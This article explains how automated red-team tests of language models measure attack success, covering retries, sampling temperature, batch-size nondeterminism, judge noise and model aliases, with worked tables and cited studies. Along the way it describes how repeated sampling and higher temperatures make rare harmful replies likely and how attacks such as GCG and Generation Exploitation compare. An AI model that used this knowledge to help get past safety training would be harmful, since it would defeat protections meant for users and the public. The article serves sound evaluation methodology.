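# Random variation, retries and model versions in automated AI red-team testing

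## What does an automated red-team test measure?

Red-teaming an AI system means attacking it to find out how it misbehaves. People can do this by hand, but they are slow and cover only a small part of the prompts a public system will receive. In automated red-teaming, a program sends the system large numbers of adversarial prompts, which try to make it do something its developer forbids, and counts how often they work.

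Testers usually report the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers use it to argue that one attack is stronger than another, that a defence works, or that one model is safer than another. Its meaning depends on how many attempts the tester allowed, who or what judged the replies, and which version of the system answered, so two careful testers can run the same attack on the same product in the same week and report very different figures.

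### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a goal, one harmful request or task that the tester tries to make the system carry out. Published test lists commonly include goals like getting help with building a phishing website, a fake page that collects passwords. The harness, the software that runs the test, obtains an attack prompt for the goal. The prompt may be the original request or a version that an attack method has reworded.

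The harness sends the prompt to the target system, which is the model plus everything around it that shapes the answer, such as the developer's standing instructions, the filters and the serving software. The model writes its reply in tokens, chunks of text that average about four characters in English by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that pick is. At low temperature the software nearly always picks the most probable token, and at high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices a program makes. Neither setting gives a tester full control. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, and OpenAI offers only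 "(mostly) deterministic" replies to users who repeat the seed and every other setting. Some providers have also withdrawn the temperature setting. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

Testers also need terms for the model that answered. A checkpoint is one exact set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved during or after training. A snapshot is a provider's fixed name for one released version, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version without any change to the user's code. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot. The company's newer model names have no date but are also snapshots.

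Based on the reply, a judge labels the attack a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. The harness stores the label, ideally with the prompt, the full reply and the settings. One query and its judged reply make up one attempt.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) turned this sequence into a shared benchmark. It found that earlier papers on automated red-teaming had used at least nine different test set-ups, with too little overlap to rank the attacks. One neglected setting, the maximum number of tokens the target may write, could change the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that number at 512 and supplied 510 harmful behaviours, a common judge and a common procedure with three steps: an attack method generates test prompts for each behaviour, the target replies, and a classifier labels the replies.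 A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the prompt asked, even if, for example, the code it wrote would not run, so that a model's willingness is measured separately from its skill. None of the 18 attack methods tested worked well on all 33 models, and none of the models held up well against every attack.

Mazeika and colleagues assumed, for efficiency, that the target always picks the most probable token. Each test prompt then has only one possible reply, so sending it again gives no new information. If the target picks tokens at random, the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time, and the tester has to decide how to count mixed results.

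### Three rates from one table

Suppose a tester takes ten goals and makes five attempts at each. In the invented results below, 1 means the attack succeeded and 0 means it failed.

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
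| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Sixteen of the fifty attempts succeeded, so the mean rate per attempt is 32%. At least one attempt succeeded for seven of the ten goals, so the any-of-5 rate is 70%. All five attempts succeeded only for goal 10, so the all-of-5 rate is 10%. A tester who stopped after one attempt per goal would have reported 20%, or 50% if the results of those attempts had matched the fourth column.

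Published work uses "ASR" for more than one of these. The formula in HarmBench gives the share of test prompts that succeed for a given behaviour. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common version that counts a goal as broken if any reply within the allowed number succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the reported figures are shares of goals, not shares of attacks as the phrase "attack success rate" suggests. They also found a narrower label, "Top-1 ASR", used in one paper for the share of goals that at least one of several prompts breaks, and in another for the share that the single best prompt template breaks.

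The pass rate is the share of tests in which the target behaved safely. It equals one minus the ASR under the same counting rule, but "any" and "all" switch. If one successful attempt is enough to count an attack as a success, the target passes only by behaving safely on all attempts. If all attempts must succeed, the target passes by behaving safely on any one of them. The target in the table behaved safely on all five attempts for three goals, so the pass rate that matches the any-of-5 ASR is 30%. It behaved safely at least once for nine goals, so the pass rate that matches the all-of-5 ASR is 90%. A developer could advertise a 90% pass rate and a critic a 70% attack success rate, and both figures would be correct counts of the same results.

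"Pass" has the opposite sense in tests of capability, where it means that the model solved the task. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the newest models solved 55% of a private set of hacking exercises at least once in ten attempts. Test software often handles both capability and red-team tests. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the manual for the Inspect test software from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists a mean, a "pass_at" function for at least one correct result in k runs and a "pass_k" function for k correct results out of k. All three can be calculated from the same repeated runs. Whoever writes the scoring code decides whether "correct" means that the attack worked or that the target refused. For the table, "pass_at" gives 70% with the first meaning and 90% with the second.

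Some programs calculate these rates with a formula, while others count outcomes. In a worked example in Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, four of five trials passed, and the software returns 0.8 for the mean, 0.99 for at least one pass and 0.33 for five passes. Counting would give 0 for the last figure, because one trial failed. The 0.33 is 0.8 to the fifth power, the chance that five new trials would all pass if each had an 80% chance of passing. Applying the same method to each goal in the table and averaging the results changes the any-of-5 rate from 70% to 59% and the all-of-5 rate from 10% to 13%.

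### An existence proof and a measured rate

Some uses of red-teaming require none of these rates. A tester who has obtained one working phishing page from the target has shown that its safeguards can fail, and the developer can start fixing them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it produces examples, not measurements. It requires one reply that is actually harmful and a reliable record of where the reply came from. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it does not show how consistently the attack works across requests and models or how much effort it takes. Fifty failed attempts also do not prove that the next one will fail.

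Reporting a rate is a larger claim, because people use it to judge cases that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity one wants to know, and "estimate" for the number one computes from the available data as a stand-in for it. They imagine a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival rate in the wider population of future patients, which is the estimand. Comparing two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one would be invalid at any sample size, because the two estimands are different quantities.

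For a test with one attempt per goal, the pair looks like this, in slightly simplified notation:

Estimand: α = P[s(L(g)) = 1], for a goal g drawn at random from a population D

Estimate: ASR = (1/n) × the sum of J(L(gᵢ)) over the n goals in the test

L(g) is the target's reply to goal g. The function s is a perfect verdict on that reply, equal to 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Nobody has such a verdict, so a test relies on J, the actual judge's verdict, which is also 1 or 0. If the tester allows k attempts, the estimand becomes the probability that at least one of k replies is harmful. This differs from the probability that a single reply is harmful, even with the same target, the same goals and a perfect judge.

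Some published comparisons have set one attack's success over many attempts against another's success on a single attempt. One group of researchers reported that their attack, which samples replies under many different settings, succeeded on 89% of goals against the model Llama 2 13B Chat, while an established attack succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first method had 392 replies per goal to choose from and the second had one. The new attack may still be better, but those two figures cannot show it. Such a mismatch is often impossible to correct later unless the original testers logged their data in fine detail, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study.

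The meaning of a test score also depends on which goals it is taken to cover. NIST's *New Report*, published by the American standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Likewise, the 70% in the table could describe only those ten goals, or it could be an estimate for harmful requests of the same kind. The estimate is more uncertain, because another ten goals would have given a different figure.

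The test prompts must also be real examples of the harmful requests the test is meant to cover. One widely cited comparison of attacks used 160 supposedly harmful prompts and reported success rates between 31% and 52% with no attack applied. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found requests such as tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for one, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A high success rate on such a list is partly due to prompts that a model is allowed to answer. Comparisons between the list's categories are also weak, since nobody has checked that the prompts about crime are as hard to refuse as the prompts about hate speech.

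To make the 70% usable, a tester would therefore have to report that seven of ten goals from a named list yielded at least one success in five attempts, as scored by a named judge, against a named model snapshot with known instructions, filters and settings.

### The same attack on Monday and Tuesday

A hypothetical tester sends an attack prompt to the model name gpt-5.2-chat-latest on Monday 9 February 2026, and the harness records a failure. On Tuesday the tester sends the same prompt to the same name, and the harness records a success. The two prompts may have reached different models, because OpenAI's *Changelog* lists a 10 February update that pointed the alias to the latest model in ChatGPT. Later that year, OpenAI also updated the alias chat-latest with new snapshots on 28 May, 24 June and 6 August.

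The new model may be less safe, but the change in result could also be random. Goal 9 in the table also failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the second, with nothing changed in between. The judge could be responsible too. It may have given different labels to two very similar replies, or it may be a commercial model that its provider has updated, a risk that Mazeika and colleagues raised in 2024 as a reason to avoid closed models as judges. The harness could also be at fault. If Monday's connection timed out and the harness records every missing reply as a failed attack, the target never refused. Even a fixed snapshot would leave some doubt, since Anthropic says that its safety classifiers and sampling software can change while a model's weights stay the same.

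The changelog entry makes it plausible that the model changed, but two attempts cannot confirm it. If the attack had a 30% chance of success on each day, a failure followed by a success would occur in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of such pairs with no change to the model, the judge or the harness.

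## Why can the same prompt be refused once and answered the next time?

The serving software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a refusal can be likely without being certain. When a tester resends a prompt to the same checkpoint, the software may pick different tokens from the same probabilities, or small differences in the arithmetic may change the probabilities themselves. Random sampling usually has a much larger effect, but arithmetic differences can still change a reply when the tester has turned sampling off.

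### From scores to probabilities

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, set out the calculation step by step. The model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the software converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

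Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

Suppose that only two tokens have a real chance of coming next. One opens a refusal and the other opens a compliant answer. If the refusing token leads by d logits, the formula becomes:

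p(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(d / T))

With a lead of 4 logits, the temperature has this effect:

| Temperature | Chance of refusing | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 93.5% | 6.5% |

The model and the prompt are the same in every row, but the model is nearly 200 times as likely to comply at temperature 1.5 as at 0.5. At temperature 1, about one tester in 56 would see it comply on the first try.

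A higher temperature can help or hurt the attacker, because it brings the two options closer to even odds. If complying had the 4-logit lead, a higher temperature would produce more refusals. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts the value usually takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding always produces a refusal.

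Other settings can remove an unlikely token before the draw. Top-p, for example, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. If that total is 95%, the refusing token's 98.2% at temperature 1 is enough by itself, so the complying token is discarded and the chance of complying falls from 1.8% to zero. At temperature 1.5 the refusing token has 93.5%, so both tokens stay and the chance of complying remains 6.5%. Two testers who both report "temperature 1" may therefore have tested different behaviour if their other settings differed.

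### How an early token commits the reply

The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model then calculates new probabilities from the longer text. A reply will probably continue as it began, whether it opened with a refusal such as "I can't" or started to answer. One unlikely token near the start can therefore lead to a long harmful reply in which every later token was a likely choice.

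The two-option example is simplified, because a real model can open a refusal in many ways and can start to answer and then stop. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that would count as a success, so a tester cannot calculate it from the first token alone and normally has to estimate it from repeated attempts.

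Runs can diverge further when the target is an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support agent, a different token can make the agent escalate a refund dispute instead of looking up the order. The agent then chooses its next step based partly on the result of that action. The agent's environment can also change between runs, for example when someone edits a web page or database entry it reads.

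### Different replies at temperature zero

The same prompt can get different replies even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

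The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Computing a model's logits takes a great many additions, and doing them in a different order can change the logits' last digits.

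Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's output for the same prompt varies mainly because of changes in the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. But repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time, and a language model normally produces its output without any operation that depends on which core finishes first. Batch size matters because the low-level GPU routines, called kernels, arrange their sums differently for different batch sizes. In a small batch, a kernel may split one long sum among several cores to keep them all busy, while in a large batch each core may handle whole sums. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits from a busy server and a quiet one, and a user cannot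 see how many other people are sending requests. A calculation is "batch-invariant" if the result for one request does not depend on the batch size.

An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports this explanation. They ran the same token sequences through a small Qwen model twice individually and once in a batch of 32. The two individual runs produced the same next token every time. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19%), and in all 62 cases the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart.

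A difference that small cannot overturn a 4-logit lead. It can change a greedy reply only where two words are nearly tied. Even a near-tie between two harmless words may be enough to change the rest of the reply, because the model then continues from different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

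Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and also varied the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps 7 bits for a number's digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23. One model was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before it answers. Its replies diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test under BF16, compared with 2.2% under FP32.

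Scores varied much less than the wording. On that mathematics test, the model's accuracy under BF16 had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across the 12 combinations. The paper's most striking figure, a standard deviation of 9 points, comes from a competition with only 30 problems, where one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. A red-team test with 30 goals would be just as sensitive to a few changed verdicts.

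### What repeatable replies cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums, so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the model ran more slowly. A job of 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, another program for serving models, built on this work.

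Higher precision also helps, but running a model entirely in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and replies diverged on fewer than 3.4% of the test problems.

Both remedies add a cost to every request. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to pay it once, in training, by teaching a model to leave fewer near-ties. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

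loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits, m is the gap the model should keep between them, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the gap is larger than m. The value of m is set to twice a nearly worst-case rounding error, because rounding can lower the highest logit and raise the second-highest at the same time, each by that error.

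On school mathematics problems, this setting reduced the number of tokens that changed with batch size by 35% compared with ordinary training on the same problems, from 197 to 128. The share of replies that differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. A gentler setting lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but it reduced the number of changed tokens by only 10%.

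The method makes changes less common but does not eliminate them. The remaining changes occurred at the same typical gap between the top two logits as before, and the benefit did not carry over to programming tasks. The trained models had fewer than half a billion parameters, and the experiments did not measure refusals.

In the same work, batching had no effect on the gap between one model's top two logits when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, with batches of 8 or 16, it changed that gap at more than half of the steps. A tester who checked a server's repeatability using only 512-token prompts would wrongly conclude that batch size never matters.

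### What a seed controls

If the temperature is above zero, a tester can try to repeat a result by fixing the seed, which determines a series of numbers between 0 and 1. The software divides that range among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities and picks the token whose share contains the next number. In the two-option example at temperature 1, refusing covers the range from 0 to 0.9820 and complying covers the rest, so 0.9815 gives a refusal.

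Suppose a different batch size shrinks the lead from 4 logits to 3.9375. This difference of 0.0625 is the smallest change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed in one model under BF16. The model now refuses only for draws up to 0.9809, so the same draw of 0.9815 makes it comply. Only about one draw in 900 would change the outcome this way, but a reply of several hundred tokens has several hundred chances for a token to change. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of the reply from different text.

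In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how far batching moves token probabilities. They ran four models 50 times per configuration on several types of GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula explains this pattern, because the same change of 0.0625 logits moves a 50% option to 51.6% but a 1.8% option only to 1.9%.

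The paper concludes that this noise also matters at ordinary temperatures. The noise makes exact replay harder but should affect a measured success rate much less, because rates of 50% and 51.6% are almost impossible to tell apart in a test of normal size.

A seed controls only the random-number generator. Hydari and Iqbal list what must match for a sampled reply to repeat exactly: the model, the full text it receives, the decoding settings, the numerical conditions and the state of the random-number generator. Testers can control all of these when they run a model on their own machines, but on a hosted service the provider controls most of them and may change its hardware or software without notice. Some providers therefore call the repeatability they offer with a seed "best-effort".

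### How often do refusals change?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) directly measured how often a red-team verdict would change. The counts of diverging text do not show this, because two replies can be worded differently and both be refusals. The study tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two public lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, without applying any attack method. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

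The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label.

| Model | All 20 replies | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests changed label at least once in 20 replies, and 5% to 12% did so in five replies at temperature 0. These figures depend on the number of replies, because a single differing label counts as a change and each additional reply is another chance to get one.

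Many of the changes were mild. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests got different labels across replies, but only 11.4% got full compliance in some replies and not in others. The rest of the 24.9% moved between refusal and partial compliance, and a test that treats partial compliance as a refusal would not record those changes.

Larsen also estimated how reliable a single test is, using replies from Llama 3.1 8B. One reply chosen at random from the 20 had the same label as the majority 92.5% of the time, so a single test would mislabel about one request in 13. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three replies and 97.8% with ten. When a single reply was compared with the majority of the five replies at the same temperature, it agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

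These percentages are somewhat too high because the reply being tested also counts toward the majority label. The majority label is also a poor reference for red-teaming. If a model refuses a request 14 times and complies 6 times, the majority label is "refusal", and a single run that ends in a refusal counts as correct. A developer would still want to know that the model complied in 30% of the runs.

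The results may not hold for larger models, because all four tested models are small by current standards. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, so a test list without them would probably produce fewer changes. Of the 112 requests that a keyword search placed in this group, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed. The share was 22% for hacking requests and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. The judge also labeled some identical replies differently, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

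That judge noise could account for part of the 5% to 12% at temperature 0, so arithmetic may not explain all of it. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tried to isolate the effect of arithmetic by giving three small models the same prompts at different batch sizes. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. In most of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently. Only one person reviewed the changes, so the lower figure is also rough.

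Batch size can change whether a model refuses a prompt, but it rarely does for the 15 models tested. The automatically measured rate of these changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across the models, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. A model's safety training method did not predict its rate, but models whose replies changed more often in general also changed their refusals more often. Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases at temperature 0, and 22 of them changed again with standard serving software, while none did with batch-invariant kernels.

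Some changes to the serving software appear to have no measurable effect on refusals. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, which speeds up the reply. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found that this had no meaningful effect on safety results across 48,072 samples. The test covered two model families on one serving program, and the result applies only to greedy decoding.

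### Does testing at temperature zero solve the problem?

Many testers set the temperature to 0 to remove the random draw. HarmBench assumed greedy decoding, and *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of harmful multiple-choice questions, used temperature 0 wherever it could to reduce variation between samples. The best argument for this is repeatability. In Larsen's data, a single greedy reply nearly always matched the majority of greedy replies, so a tester can send each request once and cover more requests with the same budget. Greedy runs also help a developer find the cause of a change, because if a stable result changes after a new filter is added, chance is a less likely explanation. Hydari and Iqbal recommend repeatable runs for this kind of diagnosis, but caution that such runs do not show how the deployed system will behave.

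That deployed system usually runs at a temperature above zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that greedy testing can certify a prompt as safe when a noticeable share of sampled replies would be harmful. In the two-option example, a greedy test records a refusal every time, while at temperature 1 the model complies in 1.8% of cases, or about 180 times in 10,000 requests. An attacker who can retry is more likely to get the model to comply than one who asks only once.

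Greedy testing can also exaggerate a risk. If the logit for complying is only 0.5 higher than the logit for refusing, a greedy test records a success every time, although the model would refuse 38% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding in effect rounds each prompt's success probability to zero or one, and these errors may partly cancel over a long list of prompts.

The available evidence does not show that greedy testing generally makes models look safer than they are. The case studies in *Stochastic CHAOS* were picked to illustrate the danger, so they cannot show how common it is. In Larsen's experiment, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, possibly because replies at that temperature were less coherent. Even when a greedy test gets the average about right, it cannot identify the prompts that succeed only occasionally, which an attacker can exploit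 by retrying.

The high agreement at temperature 0 does not resolve this objection, because it measures only how well greedy replies match each other. A tester who wants to know how often users will receive harmful answers should test at the settings users get and send each prompt several times. For tests of reasoning, Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend several sampled runs with error bars if the budget allows, and FP32 for a single greedy run. Greedy runs are still useful as a separate check when a developer is looking for the cause of a failure. Testers of the newer Claude models that accept only a temperature of 1.0 have no greedy option and need repeated runs in any case.

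## How much do retries raise the chance of a successful attack?

Every repeated run gives the attack another chance to work, whether a tester or an attacker is making the attempts. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is then 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

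P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%, even though no single attempt has become more effective. While this chance is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts (k). It then grows more slowly, because a further attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. It reaches 50% after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts when p is 1%.

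A tester does not know p and has to work from stored results. Putting the observed share of successes into the formula tends to give too low an answer when there are few attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, a study of repeated attacks on defended models, count combinations instead. If M attempts at a goal produced c successes, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one success is:

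1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Goal 8 in the invented results near the start had two successes in five attempts. Five attempts contain ten pairs, three of which contain no success, so the any-of-2 rate is 70%. The retry formula gives 64% using the observed success rate of 40%. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, uses the matching formula for all-of-k rates, C(c, k) / C(M, k), which gives 10% for the same goal. Neither counting formula works when k is larger than M, so predicting the risk of a thousand attempts from a hundred requires further assumptions.

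### Why the average success probability is not enough

The retry formula describes one goal, but a test covers many goals, and p differs between them. Suppose two suites of 100 goals both have an average p of 5%. In the first, every goal has a p of 5%, so the any-of-20 rate is 64%. In the second, five goals break on every attempt and the other 95 never do, so the any-of-20 rate is 5%, the same as the rate for one attempt. The average p alone does not distinguish the two suites.

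Most real suites lie between these extremes. If ten goals had a p of 50% and the rest had zero, the average would again be 5% and the any-of-20 rate would be 10%. If the attempts at each goal are independent, putting the average into the retry formula gives the highest any-of-k rate that a suite with that average can have. This is because a given increase in p raises a goal's any-of-k rate most when p is low. Raising p from zero to 5% adds 64 percentage points to a goal's any-of-20 rate, while raising it from 95% to 100% adds almost nothing.

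In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested retries on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They sent each prompt to Qwen 2.5 7B five times, and then 150 times in a separate run. The share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of an unsafe reply on each try, about 1,840 prompts would have produced at least one in the first run and practically all 5,694 in the second.

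Five attempts per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate but far too few to find all the prompts that could fail. A prompt with a p of 5% has a 77% chance of producing no failures in five attempts. Of the 4,923 prompts with no failure in the short run, 790 failed in the long one. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a small statistical model on the wording of the prompts and the results of the short run, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. In the top tenth of that ranking, 41% later failed, compared with 16% overall, so some of the variation in p depends on the content of the prompt. The exact counts are less certain, because the automatic labels agreed with a human's on only 80% of 200 replies, and a longer run creates more opportunities for a reply to be wrongly labeled a failure.

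With enough retries, the ranking of two models can reverse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any attack method. They compared one greedy reply per request with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
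|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave them to more. Such a reversal occurs when one model has a few requests with a high chance of success per attempt and the other has many with a low chance. Which model is safer then depends on the number of attempts.

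### How 392 attempts came to be compared with one

The earlier comparison of 89% with 31% was between two attacks that sampled very different numbers of replies per goal. Generation Exploitation, the apparent winner, leaves the request unchanged and samples eight replies under each of 49 decoding settings, for a total of 392. A scoring model then picks the most promising one. The other attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), spends 500 steps searching for text to append to the request, and the researchers tested only one reply to the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the versions produced during its search.

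To test whether decoding settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran 100 unaltered requests, taking 49 replies under each setting and adding two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

The two rates came apart because a higher temperature changed how p was spread over the requests. For many requests p fell, but many others moved from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled in the average. They do not cancel under retries, because a request that already succeeds often can lose some of its p and still break within 49 attempts, while a request that used to be hopeless gains a real chance. An invented example with 100 requests shows how large the effect can be:

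| | Lower temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| p for 20 of the requests | 100% | 60% |
| p for the other 80 | 0% | 10% |
| One-attempt rate | 20% | 20% |
| Any-of-49 rate | 20% | 99.5% |

This shift away from zero and one fits the softmax formula. But the average can change too. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature.

These results also cast doubt on claims that an elaborate attack beats simply asking. In the earlier comparison with 160 partly harmless requests, each of the 17 attack methods got about 50 attempts per goal, while the unaltered requests got only one and succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to that model 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best attack in the original comparison had reached 88%, and most of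 the others were below 60%. A different judge scored the 83%, so it is not directly comparable with those figures, and temperature 2.0 is far above what most users get. Even so, much of the attacks' apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

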